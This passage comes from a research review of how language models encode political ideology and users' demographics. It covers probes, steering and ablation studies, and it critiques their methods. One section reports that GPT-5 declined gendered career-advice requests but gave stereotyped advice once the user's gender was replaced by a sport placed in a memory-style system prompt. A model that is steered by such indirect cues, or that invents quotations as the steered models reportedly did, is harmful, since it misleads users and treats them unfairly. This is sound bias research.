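The first uses news outlets. Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates political slant, has articles scored by groups of at least three analysts, with the left, the centre and the right each represented. It combines these ratings into a score for each outlet. The researchers took 400 popular outlets and prompted the models for a statement that each one "reported". They then applied the probes trained on politicians, unchanged. The correlations in the table, 0.72 to 0.80, are high for probes never trained on an outlet. An outlet such as Fox News has no voting record, so the models can't rely on a memorised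 DW-NOMINATE score for it. They must encode something that conservative outlets share with conservative politicians.

This still doesn't prove that the scale is graded. The calculation for the parties applies to any list split into equal halves, so a predictor that only separated the more conservative half of the outlets from the rest would score between 0.75 and 0.87. But outlets have no party membership to show which half they belong to, and sorting those near the middle already requires some information about how conservative each one is.

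The second reply comes from applying the probes to each token as a model writes an essay. When Mistral wrote that immigration can bring a country many benefits, the reading moved left, and when it wrote that immigration can cause problems, the reading moved right. A memorised list of politicians' scores would not produce this pattern. But the researchers present these passages as illustrations and leave a systematic evaluation to later work.

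The level of such readings is also hard to interpret. Across 90 unsteered essays per model, the average reading was slightly right of zero in all three models, from 0.05 to 0.14. Yet when the researchers had a model rate unsteered statements on the same nine issues, the ratings were left of centre. This suggests that zero on a scale fitted to politicians' names need not mean the political centre in ordinary prose, although the two results do not directly contradict each other because the prompts differed.

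Wu and colleagues' results are also evidence against simple memorisation. ChatGPT rated the Democrat Joe Manchin as more conservative than the Republican Susan Collins, although no Democratic senator is to the right of a Republican on DW-NOMINATE. It placed Bernie Sanders at the liberal end, as did political activists in a survey, whereas his occasional votes against the Democrats pull his DW-NOMINATE score towards the centre. ChatGPT therefore seems to draw on reputation as well as voting. If the smaller models do the same, a probe could lose points for placing Sanders where most observers would put him, because it is scored against DW-NOMINATE.

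A model might associate Rand Paul's name with conservatism without preparing to write as a conservative. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a Brown University thesis (Nourji, 2026), tested this with a control prompt that contained the politician's name but asked the model only to spell it backwards. New probes trained on these activations still predicted DW-NOMINATE, with best-head correlations of 0.771 in Llama 2, 0.682 in Llama 3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen 2.5. With Kim and colleagues' original prompt, the same models reached 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833.

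Much of what the probes recover is therefore available from the name alone, even when the task has nothing to do with politics. The control scores are close to 0.75, the score a probe would get by separating the parties correctly and ordering people within each party at random. The probes recover more when the model is asked for a political statement, but it is unclear whether this reflects a perspective the model is adopting or just more information about the person.

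In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) applied probes trained on text to Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both images and text. Across 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the average reading correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.54. For 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, readings averaged by politician correlated at 0.58. Zhang thinks the model may recognise some of the faces, in which case the portraits, like names, would give it access to the politicians' reputations. Recognition is a less complete explanation for the Twitter result because many of those images show crowds, rallies or graphics.

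### Steering statements to the left and right

Steering provides the best evidence that the direction is more than a record of reputations, because the prompts named no politician. Kim and colleagues asked each model for a statement on one of nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change, and started the answer with "I believe that". At every token, they steered the selected heads along their probe directions, with a number α setting the strength. A positive α pushes to the right and a negative α to the left. They used seven values of α from −30 to 30 and six head counts from 16 to 96, which produced 1,134 essays across three models and nine issues.

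To measure political slant, the researchers had ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rate 21 of the essays on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o then rated the same essays, and its ratings agreed closely with the human averages (intraclass correlation 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the researchers used GPT-4o to rate all 1,134 essays. The human check was small, and all 21 essays came from Llama 2.

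When the researchers steered 64 or more heads, α correlated with the slant of the essays at 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. The researchers suggest that people take a wider range of positions on the first two. Without steering, Llama 2 defended same-sex marriage as a fundamental right. Steered to the right, it contradicted itself, writing that anyone should be able to marry the person of their choice and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

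Steering also worked on two subjects too recent for Llama 2's training data, a US law on nuclear energy and a strike by car workers. The researchers supplied neutral summaries of the facts, and α correlated with slant at 0.479 and 0.470. The model supported the nuclear law in both directions, stressing the climate and disadvantaged communities when steered left, and national security and dependence on Russia and China when steered right. It could not have copied these positions from articles about the law, though its training data surely included many arguments about nuclear power.

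Steering the attention heads from which a probe can decode a politician's position does not always change what the model writes. In Llama 2, steering heads in the first 21 layers shifted the slant (a correlation of 0.540), but steering heads in the last 11 layers had no measurable effect (−0.022), even though one of the ten most predictive heads was in layer 26. The late-layer result is also a partial control, since it shows that not every push along a probe's direction shifts the slant. Kim and colleagues report no comparison with random directions.

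These experiments changed the opinions in a piece of writing. Decisions may be harder to change, since Zhang found that the same kind of steering mostly failed to alter simulated votes.

### Parties and parliaments outside the United States

A direction learned from Congress might capture the difference between left and right in general, or only the difference between Democrats and Republicans. Kim and colleagues applied their Llama 2 probes, again without retraining, to 411 parties in other countries. They compared the predictions with scores from the Manifesto Project, a dataset that places parties between left and right. The overall correlation was 0.531. It was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or even negative in some other countries. Most countries have only a few parties, so the national figures are rough. The four countries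 named here are all English-speaking, and their correlations may be high because their politics resemble American politics or because the model's training data contains more text about them.

Nourji trained new probes for Europe instead of reusing the American ones. The subjects were 695 members, from 15 countries, of the European Parliament that sat from 1999 to 2004. Their scores came from a dataset that applies the NOMINATE method to the Parliament's votes. The prompts followed Kim and colleagues' wording, with the place and year changed.

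| Best single head | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congresses, 1999–2005 (range of three) | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The results for American politicians from the same years rule out age as the main reason for the gap. Nourji suggests that English-language training data mention most European members less often, that much of the text about them is in other languages, and that the European left–right scale may not match the American one. The party calculation suggests that some of the gap could also come from how the politicians are distributed rather than how well the models represent them. Congress has two well-separated blocs, which raise the correlation of any probe that can distinguish them. The European Parliament has several political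 groups, so whether a member is broadly left or right may be less useful for predicting that member's rank.

Nourji also ranked all the heads in a model by how well they predicted American positions and again by how well they predicted European ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, compared with only 0.48 to 0.62 when one of the rankings came from the task of spelling names backwards. The same heads thus tend to carry political information about both continents. This doesn't show that they carry it along the same direction, because one head's activations can contain many directions and Nourji compared the heads' scores, not the probes' weights. Applying the American probes' weights to the European members would test whether the direction is shared.

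### One axis or several

The European voting scores have a second dimension, which measures support for or opposition to European integration. Nourji left it out, so the study extends the single axis to Europe without testing whether one axis is enough. There is good reason to doubt that it is. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of France's National Front, which is commonly called far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies. A single score for such a party hides the difference between its economic positions and its other positions.

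Hu and colleagues divided politics into four dimensions, which they took from an online political quiz.

| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | markets |
| Diplomatic | international cooperation | nation |
| Civil | liberty | authority |
| Social | progress | tradition |

One study created about 10,000 statements on 17 topics, each expressing the left or right side of one political dimension. It used these statements to compute directions in the activations of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The first of three methods took the difference between the average activations of left and right statements, the second took the main axis of variation across pairs of opposed statements, and the third trained a logistic regression. The regression was the most accurate, correctly sorting 92% to 96% of held-out statements, depending on the model. These figures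 are averages across dimensions, using the best layer for each. The difference of averages scored 64% to 92%, and the main axis of variation scored 50% to 84%.

High accuracy on each dimension doesn't show that the dimensions are distinct, because a probe trained on a single left-right axis also did well on statements like those it was trained on. On new material from two political questionnaires, the single-axis probe lost accuracy, while the separate probes stayed accurate. This suggests that the single-axis probe had partly learned features of the training statements that do not generalise.

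Hu and colleagues also compared the directions with one another. In layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, a left-wing direction, which they identify as equality, correlated at 0.85 with the right-wing direction for authority. By layer 28 the correlation had fallen to −0.17. Because the method is the same in both layers, this change is better understood as a property of the model than as the method disentangling the concepts, which is how they describe it. Left and right statements overlap almost completely in the early layers, so early directions may mostly reflect features that have little to do with politics. In the later layers, directions within a dimension stay closely related while those from different dimensions become more distinct.

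In their examples, the researchers steered Mistral-7B's answers about taxes and inheritance. Steering left produced doubts about whether inheritance was a legitimate form of wealth, while steering right produced enthusiastic answers. Steering further right produced strings of agreement with no sentence structure. To test whether the model uses separate political axes, researchers could steer only the economic direction and then ask about policing or religion. If those answers also shifted, the model would be using something closer to a single axis, even if a probe can find several directions.

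Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare senators on gun control and on abortion, as well as on general ideology. Sanders was at the liberal end of the general scale but in the middle of the Democrats on guns. Collins and Lisa Murkowski, two Republicans who describe themselves as pro-choice, were among the Democrats on abortion. The gun scale also predicted senators' votes on a 2022 gun law better than general ideology did, and that law passed after the model's training data ended. ChatGPT can evidently distinguish a politician's position on one issue from their overall position, though this evidence comes from its answers and not its activations.

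A general left–right direction can exist alongside directions for particular issues. When positions on taxes, guns and abortion usually go together, as they do in Congress, a probe trained on overall voting will find what those positions have in common. That shared component will place most American politicians well but the National Front badly. Ordinary people may combine positions more freely than party members do. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), which probed a model as it read tweets, also suggests that partisanship has several dimensions inside the model.

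## Inferring the politics of the person who wrote a text

Most people who use a chatbot are not public figures, so a model cannot associate their names with a political reputation and has to infer their leaning from what they write. Two studies published in 2026 tested how much political information ordinary text contains. One probed a model while it read politicians' tweets, and the other asked models to guess the party of people on internet forums.

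### A text's politics and its author's

Recognising a political text is different from inferring its author's leaning. A Democrat on a debating site may argue against gun control for practice, and a model that detects only the text's conservative slant will get the author's politics wrong. A text can also reveal its author's politics without expressing a political view. The Republican senator Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, and a reader who knows this can infer the author's party from the greeting.

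Politicians mostly write what their party believes, so a probe trained on their tweets can succeed by detecting the slant of the text, the author's party or the author's identity.

### A partisan direction in congressional tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the political scientist Wendy Tam used 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. She asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to identify the author's party from the text of one tweet at a time. The model was right 64.4% of the time. She then trained a logistic regression at each of the model's 32 layers to predict the party from the activation at the tweet's last token.

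In the first five layers, the probes' AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and peaked at 0.945. At layer 18, where Tam later steered the model, it was 0.935 on held-out tweets, or 0.945 by a less conservative calculation. She suggests that the earliest layers capture little beyond surface cues in the words. But the early scores may be low simply because the last token's activation starts out with information about that token alone, and attention heads bring in the rest of the tweet over several layers.

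Tam takes the gap between 64.4% and 0.945 as evidence that the model encodes much more partisanship than it reports. But accuracy and AUC are on different scales. Suppose a share q of each party's tweets contain no clue, while all the others are unmistakable. An ideal reader gets half of the blank tweets right by guessing, so

accuracy = 1 − q/2

AUC compares one Republican tweet with one Democratic tweet, and the comparison is a coin toss only if both are blank:

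AUC = 1 − q²/2

If a third of the tweets are blank, this reader has an accuracy of 83% and an AUC of 0.944, so a fairer comparison for Tam's model is roughly 64% against 83%.

Tam also argues that tweets without a partisan signal lower accuracy but not the probe's score. The formulas show that these tweets lower both scores, though AUC falls less. The tweets also cannot explain the whole gap. To reduce accuracy to 64.4% on their own, they would have to make up about 71% of the dataset, and the AUC would then be at most 0.75.

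Some of the remaining difference probably comes from training. The probe learned how members of Congress wrote in those years by training on about 150,000 labelled tweets, whereas the prompted model received no examples. The model might also answer "Democrat" too often, which would lower its accuracy even if it ranked the tweets well. Researchers could check this by computing an AUC from the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers.

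### Recognising the party or the politician

Tam tested each probe by cross-validation, splitting the tweets into five parts and holding out each part in turn. She does not report keeping all of a politician's tweets in the same part. The dataset contains about 350 tweets for each of the 535 seats in Congress, so a random split would put tweets by almost every member in both the training and the test data. The probe could then learn that tweets about Kentucky and Festivus come from a Republican, without learning anything that applies to a new author.

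Having the same authors in the training and test data would inflate the AUC by an unknown amount. The dataset includes each author's Twitter handle, so it would be easy to hold out all the tweets by some authors. Holding out tweets from one period would be a further test, because attacks on the administration suggest a Republican author only while a Democrat is president, and the tweets cover both Donald Trump's first term and part of Joe Biden's.

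Tam also reports no baseline for predictions made from the tweets' wording alone. This matters because Garg found that such predictions nearly matched published probe scores for several attributes of chatbot users.

### What the direction contains

Tam also tried subtracting the average activation for Democratic tweets from the average for Republican ones, the simple method that worked well for sentiment. The resulting direction had an AUC of only 0.715 at layer 18. She concludes from this that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension. That may be true, but the low score doesn't establish it, because the probe also uses a single direction and does far better.

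A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number in each activation is the party, +1 or −1, plus a number t that depends on the topic, and the second number is t alone. If both parties cover the same topics, their averages differ only in the first number. Projecting an activation onto the difference-of-averages direction therefore gives ±1 + t, and if t varies widely, the result depends mostly on the topic. A probe can subtract the second number from the first, which leaves exactly ±1. But steering along that probe's direction would also change the second number, and therefore the topic.

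Tam trained a sparse autoencoder to break the partisan direction into parts. This kind of network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at once. A classifier that used only the autoencoder's features reached an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, so they captured most of the signal.

Five of the ten features with the largest weights had recognisable partisan content. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration, and the 30 tweets that activated it most all pointed in the Republican direction. Another responded to voting rights, and its top 30 tweets all pointed in the Democratic direction. But one of the ten responded to heated rhetoric from both parties. The partisan features resemble talking points, which suggests that the probe relies heavily on the politics of the text.

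The probe also responds to writing style. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, applied the same direction to 84 short prompts, some about cooking or other everyday matters. Nearly all the prompts scored on the Republican side of zero, although the model's replies were balanced. On 83 of them, the largest contribution came from a feature that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets Tam examined for this feature. The probe might therefore score a person of any party as slightly Republican if they write in numbered lists.

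### Steering and ablation

For the steering experiments, Tam used 150 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences about contested issues. She pushed the activations at layer 18 to the left or right by 15% to 30% of their length. Steering reversed the position expressed in some answers. Given "Medicare for All would", the model praised a more equitable system when steered left and described "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right.

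In other answers, steering changed the tone or sources but not the position. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right, but it quoted the Democratic senator Harry Reid when steered left and cited medical associations when steered right. It also attributed statements to real politicians that Tam could not trace to them. For example, it presented the "nightmare" line as part of a quotation from a Republican congressman that included a specific estimate of the tax increase.

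Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions that were not openly political. When asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and cheaper cities such as Tulsa and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy did not change in any obviously partisan way.

Tam calls these shifts systematic and predictable, but some of her examples shifted in the opposite direction. On enlarging the Supreme Court, steering right produced "a power grab by Trump" followed by a defence of enlargement, while steering left produced a quotation in which Barack Obama called enlargement a threat to democracy. *The Neutral Mask* acknowledges that steering sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. The examples show what steering can do, but Tam doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts produced the expected shift, so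 they don't show how reliable it is.

Tam does not report steering with random directions either. The contrast between the two lists of cities is some evidence that the direction has political content, and the prompts about cars and energy suggest that steering does not disrupt every answer. The invented sources are weaker evidence, because the model still fabricated a newspaper byline when she ablated the direction on the Supreme Court prompt. Some of the inventions may therefore have little to do with partisanship.

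Ablation gave uneven results. Afterward, the model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a dull biographical note, but it completed "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Other completions still leaned left. Tam suggests that the model's lean may be spread throughout its weights, that partisanship may occupy several dimensions, or that later layers may restore what the ablation removed. In *The Neutral Mask*, the unaltered model completed the same Medicare prompt with a neutral description. If both experiments used the same prompt format, ablation introduced the slant against Medicare for All.

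*The Neutral Mask* also compares the chat model with its base version, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. Steering with individual features made the base model's text partisan on political prompts but left the chat model's text balanced. Tam's conclusion that assistant training cuts the causal link between partisan features and the text is too strong, because training may only have weakened the link. Steering with the full direction does change the chat model's text, and at the highest setting the features for political content moved the partisan score only about an eighth as far as the full direction did.

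### From politicians to users

*The Amplifying Mirror* describes partisan bias as part of how models "encode information about their users", but its experiments do not test whether models encode a user's politics. The labels describe the politicians who wrote the tweets, and the model received each tweet as a text to process. None of the steered prompts came from a user with known politics. Tam shifted the model's activations along the direction herself and did not test whether a conservative user would cause the same shift.

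Her argument therefore has two untested steps. The direction must respond to a user's political leaning in conversation, even when the user is discussing something other than politics, and the response must be large enough to change the answer. Steering shows only that an artificial push can change the answer. *The Neutral Mask* is more careful, since it warns about what would follow *if* the model's representation of its user includes party.

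### Guessing the party of forum users

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, studied people who were not politicians. They took 22,265 arguments from the debating site Debate.org, written by 3,511 users who had named their party in their profiles. The labels come from those profiles, so a Democrat who argues a conservative case is still labelled a Democrat.

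They also collected comments from 1,992 Reddit users, whom they labelled by their activity in one conservative and one Democratic community. They kept only users whose comments there had been well received on average, then removed those two communities from the test data. Each text consisted of everything one user had written in one of the other communities.

The researchers asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B to name the author's party and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. They report macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each party, then averages the two parties' scores. Random guessing scores about 0.5. For the user scores below, they took a majority vote among GPT-4o's most confident guesses.

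| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One political text | 0.711 | 0.776 |
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| All of a user's political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |
| All of a user's non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |

Non-political texts that individually reveal little about their author's politics can reveal a lot when combined. The Reddit users had about 23 texts each, compared with about six for the Debate.org users. If a model guessed correctly from each text 60% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 23 texts would be right about 84% of the time. The actual gain from combining guesses should be smaller because a model will repeatedly misjudge someone whose tastes are unusual for their politics, so its errors are not independent.

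According to the abstract, language models significantly outperform traditional machine learning, but for non-political writing the advantage was often small. The next table compares the language models with conventional classifiers trained on labelled posts from the same sites. Each test used only a fifth of the data, which helps explain why the user scores are lower than those above.

| Non-political texts | Debate.org, per text | Debate.org, per user | Reddit, per text | Reddit, per user |
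|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional classifier | 0.612 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.619 |
| GPT-4o, majority vote | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o, most confident guesses | same | 0.649 | same | 0.689 |
| Llama, majority vote | 0.595 | 0.612 | 0.520 | 0.529 |
| Llama, most confident guesses | same | 0.617 | same | 0.640 |

On Reddit, Llama beat the best conventional classifier only when its confidence ratings were used. Lee and colleagues used a simple majority vote for the conventional classifiers because, they write, those models do not generate confidence scores. But several, including logistic regression, produce probabilities that could serve the same purpose. It is more impressive that the language models came close to or exceeded these classifiers without any labelled examples from the sites.

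Another of their checks is relevant to the problem of repeated authors in Tam's study. When they allowed at most ten posts per Debate.org user, the best score from a conventional classifier on single non-political texts fell from 0.612 to 0.577, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.628. We would expect this if the trained classifiers had partly learned the habits of prolific users. But the limit also left them with less training data, which could also explain the drop.

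### Religion, cars and Taylor Swift

Texts about some topics revealed much more about the writer's politics than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from users' texts about religion and 0.698 from those about science, close to the 0.750 for politics itself. Texts about sport, music, fashion and films revealed less. The models were more confident about texts containing words such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Some informative words were common in both parties. For example, Democrats and Republicans wrote about the minimum wage at similar rates, so a model had to use the context to tell them apart.

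"Non-political" is a loose label for some of these texts. It covers every category except politics, and on Reddit those categories include communities devoted to Fox News and anarcho-capitalism. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to remove texts that looked political. GPT-4o's score for single Reddit texts fell to 0.578, but its score per user was still 0.722. The filter was far from perfect, so some political content surely remained. Even so, the results show that ordinary writing often contains clues to its author's party and models can extract them when asked. Lee and colleagues warn that this makes political targeting easier and call for updated privacy rules.

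The study cannot show whether a model infers party without being asked, because the request to guess may lead it to combine clues it would otherwise not use. The models also read the posts as documents to classify, so the author was again someone other than the user.

Tam used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model as Lee and colleagues, so researchers could easily test whether Tam's direction separates Republicans from Democrats in the non-political Debate.org posts. If it separated them only in political posts, it would mainly be detecting partisan text.

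### The missing experiment

To test the claim about users, researchers need conversations with real people whose politics they know. They would train a probe on some people's conversations and test it on others', then compare it with a classifier that uses only the words. They would also ask the model the same political question at the end of each conversation. If ablating the probe's direction brought the answers to left-wing and right-wing users closer together, and ablating a random direction did not, the model would be using what it had inferred about the user's politics.

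*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study so far. It used 26,521 English conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States who reported their own political stance. The researchers trained linear probes on two open models to predict political stance and other attributes, such as age and education. They also used a second set of conversations that did not record political stance. The best probes for any attribute reached a macro F1 of only about 0.7 when separating two equally large groups, such as left-leaning and right-leaning users.

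In a separate test, Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions on politics, salaries, law, medicine and benefits to the end of the conversations. Political leaning was among the attributes that affected the answers least, and the topic of the conversation affected them more. Models gave more liberal answers to political questions after conversations about racism or *The Handmaid's Tale*, and more conservative answers after conversations about pets. A model could therefore give left-wing and right-wing users different answers because they discuss different things, without inferring anyone's politics.

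These results are evidence against a strong, easily read representation of the user's politics in such conversations. But the researchers who built the dataset wrote the opening prompt for about three-quarters of the conversations, which limited how much people revealed about themselves. Neplenbroek and colleagues also did not steer or ablate the directions they found, so they did not test whether the models used them.

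Behavioural studies have found larger effects when users give clearer signals. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT inferred political views from personas that never stated them, and that its answers followed those views. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their views through small talk. On abortion, some systems adapted their answers to the user, while others mostly declined to take a position. Neither study examined activations or used real people.

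Data for the full experiment already exist. The conversations with recorded political stances come from a larger collection, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The collection covers 3,603 participants and five languages, and includes 27,961 conversations in which the participants wrote the opening message themselves.

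## What a chatbot encodes about the person it is talking to

Unlike the politicians and forum users in the previous studies, a chatbot's user is talking to the model, and a good answer often depends on who that user is. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, give the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A model may reply with the euro rate, although the user never said where they live.

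Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce use two tests to decide whether they have found a language model's user model, meaning its representation of the user. The representation should match how the language model later treats the user, and changing it should change that treatment.

Most of the direct evidence concerns demographic attributes such as age, gender, race and class, rather than mood or politics, partly for practical reasons. A user can state their gender in three words, and that usually holds for the whole conversation, whereas a mood can change from one message to the next. Gender and age also affect the answers to many everyday questions, such as what to wear to a wedding, so researchers can ask one of these questions to find out what a model has assumed about the user. Political leaning visibly affects fewer everyday answers, and private individuals have no public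 voting records from which to calculate a political score.

### Role-played users

This work began with a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues of the open chatbot Llama-2-Chat 13B. Real conversations with users of known demographics were scarce, so the researchers had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses. They then trained linear probes to recover these attributes from the chatbot's activations.

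The researchers at first included non-binary users, but dropped the category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. This is a general weakness of role-play, since a simulated user writes what another language model associates with such a person, and a probe may therefore learn a stereotype.

Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. The "reading" probes used activations taken after an added prompt that asked about the user. The "control" probes, which were used for steering, took activations from the end of the user's own message. The reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate, depending on the attribute, and the control probes 91% to 96%, but Garg came close to these scores using only the wording of the conversations. The control probes are better evidence about ordinary use, because asking about the user's age may cause the model to infer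 an age it would not otherwise compute.

*What Kind of User Are You?*, the researchers' 2025 follow-up, used such probes to steer chatbots on 120 user requests and found the same effect in every chatbot tested. Steering changed the answers in the same way as stating the attribute in the conversation. When the researchers gradually raised the model's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the items it suggested also changed gradually.

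This result is stronger than most steering results because the steered answers are compared with those the model gives when a user states the attribute. Many ways of steering a model might make its suggestions more expensive, but few would reproduce what it suggests to someone who has said they are rich.

It is less clear how much a subtle clue affects the model's answer. The researchers deleted single words from users' messages and found that one word can change the probe's output. In the steering experiments, changing the activations that the probe reads also changed the answer, but the researchers chose the size of that change. A hobby mentioned in passing may change the activations much less.

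They also applied the gender probe, without retraining, to comments by Reddit users who had reported their gender, and it was right 89.5% of the time. The probe had therefore learned something that also distinguishes real men's and women's writing. The figure would be less impressive if most of the commenters were the same gender. People also write Reddit comments for each other rather than for a chatbot, and the probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on real chatbot conversations did much worse.

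### Telling the user from the neighbour

A probe trained only on people who talk about themselves might respond to any mention of poverty, including a neighbour's. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti designed their training data to prevent this. In each of 2,500 prompts, the user states their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), and also mentions somebody with different attributes. For example, one user says "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". Another 500 prompts revealed nothing about the user. They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten languages so that the probes would not depend on English.

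They ran these prompts through four open models and trained a logistic regression to predict each attribute from the last token's activations. At the best layer, the AUC was at least 0.99 for the three larger models (14 to 24 billion parameters) and 0.92 for OLMo (1 billion). A more flexible probe did no better on OLMo.

Since "rich" and "poor" both occur in the example, a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the user is talking about money. It could still rely on the phrase "I'm poor", so the researchers also tried messages that only imply the user's attributes. In one, a pregnant user describes a poor Black man giving up his seat for her at a bus stop. The probes still performed well. A probe applied to the conservative uncle's letter might attribute his politics to the user. These probes largely avoid that mistake for demographics, at least when the message makes clear who is who.

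The probes also worked almost as well five or more turns after the user had stated the attributes. Researchers who looked for a similarly lasting record of a speaker's emotion in Claude did not find one. Gender may be easier to track because later messages rarely change it. As with emotion, though, the model may be looking up the original statement rather than keeping a running record.

### Names, jobs and sports

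Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the same probes to messages that stated none of the three attributes, including some in which users gave only a name. In Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, the gender probe separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989. The race probe separated surnames common among Black Americans from those common among White Americans with an AUC of 0.984.

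In other messages, users mentioned one of 50 occupations. The researchers compared the probes' readings with US statistics on the share of women in each occupation and on its hourly wages. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Model | Gender reading and share of women | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

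The models' gender associations closely match the workforce, but their class associations match it less reliably. A similar pattern appeared when users mentioned food, clothes, music or sports. The researchers compared GPT-OSS with a survey in which 398 Americans rated such items, using only pairs that people rated clearly differently. The model ordered about 80% of the pairs as people did for gender and race, and 68% for class, where guessing would give 50%. For clothes and music, its class readings were barely better than guessing.

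These associations probably come from the training text. OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could sample passages about each occupation and sport and record the gender of the person in them. The share of women in the passages correlated at about 0.8 with the gender the probe predicted when a user mentioned the same job or sport. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Retraining the model on altered text would show whether the passages cause the association.

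These readings may also reflect a word such as "nanny" rather than the user. The test messages don't rule this out, because the job in them was always the user's. A useful control would be "I've just hired a nanny". If the probe classified that user as female too, it would be detecting the word's associations, even though it can distinguish a user from a neighbour when their attributes are stated.

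Names may also matter less when they are a small part of a message. *It's How You Ask* placed a name at the end of a longer message, averaged the activations over the whole text, and could decode the name's gender only 72% of the time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used messages that contained little besides the name, and read the activations at only the last token.

### Career advice from a sport

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the directions affect what a model writes by steering the open models and asking them to guess something about the user. Steering further along the race direction shifted the model's guess about where the user's parents came from between France and Nigeria. One of the other two directions shifted guesses between the names Luna and Max, and the other between the South Bronx and Manhattan. Because the questions asked directly about the user, the results show less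 about how steering affects answers to ordinary requests.

Career advice is a more realistic test. The researchers asked models to choose between two jobs for a user, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. When the user asked "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, declined more than 98% of the requests and asked for more context. The researchers then replaced the user's gender with a sport the user played. They put the sport in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation, and formatted it like a chatbot's memory from earlier chats. This time GPT-5 gave advice, which varied with the gender associated with the sport.

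The paper is inconsistent about the size of this effect. According to the main text, GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases after a male-associated sport and in 62.5% after a female-associated one, a gap of about 20 points. But a figure caption describes the same numbers as the share of stereotypical recommendations. If the caption is right, GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically female job in 62.5% of cases after a female-associated sport and the male job in 37.5%, which makes the gap about 45 points.

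The user's sport changed GPT-5's career advice, but it is unclear whether the model inferred a gender from the sport, because the researchers tested only its behaviour and had no access to its activations. The model might associate boxing directly with certain jobs. GPT-OSS, which was also in the career test, is an open model, so researchers could investigate this by ablating its gender direction while leaving the sport in the system prompt. If the advice to boxers and softball players became more similar, an inferred gender probably caused some of the original difference.

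### Who the user is and who the model takes the user to be

So far, "the user's gender" has referred to two different targets for a probe. A probe can target the user's actual gender (the true attribute) or the gender the model attributes to the user, judging by its answers or behaviour (the revealed belief).

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a case in which an invented user says they like the gym and lifting heavy weights, then asks for the box of basic facts that might appear in a Wikipedia article about them. The model fills in the gender as male.

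Suppose the user is a woman but the model treats her as a man. A probe trained on users' true genders might pick up some other clue in her message and correctly return "female", but that would not predict what the model does next. A probe trained on the model's revealed beliefs would return "male", which is false but predicts the fact box. If she then asked what to wear to a friend's wedding, the same mistake might lead the model to recommend a suit. Anyone who wants to predict or correct such answers needs to know what the model has assumed about the user, whether or not it is true.

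Choi and colleagues measure a model's beliefs about the user through its behaviour. They continue a conversation with a question whose answer depends on the attribute they are measuring. For example, they ask where to renew a driving licence, and if the model recommends an office in Tokyo, its answer implies that the user lives in Japan. A second language model classifies what each answer implies about the user, and the researchers average the results over several answers.

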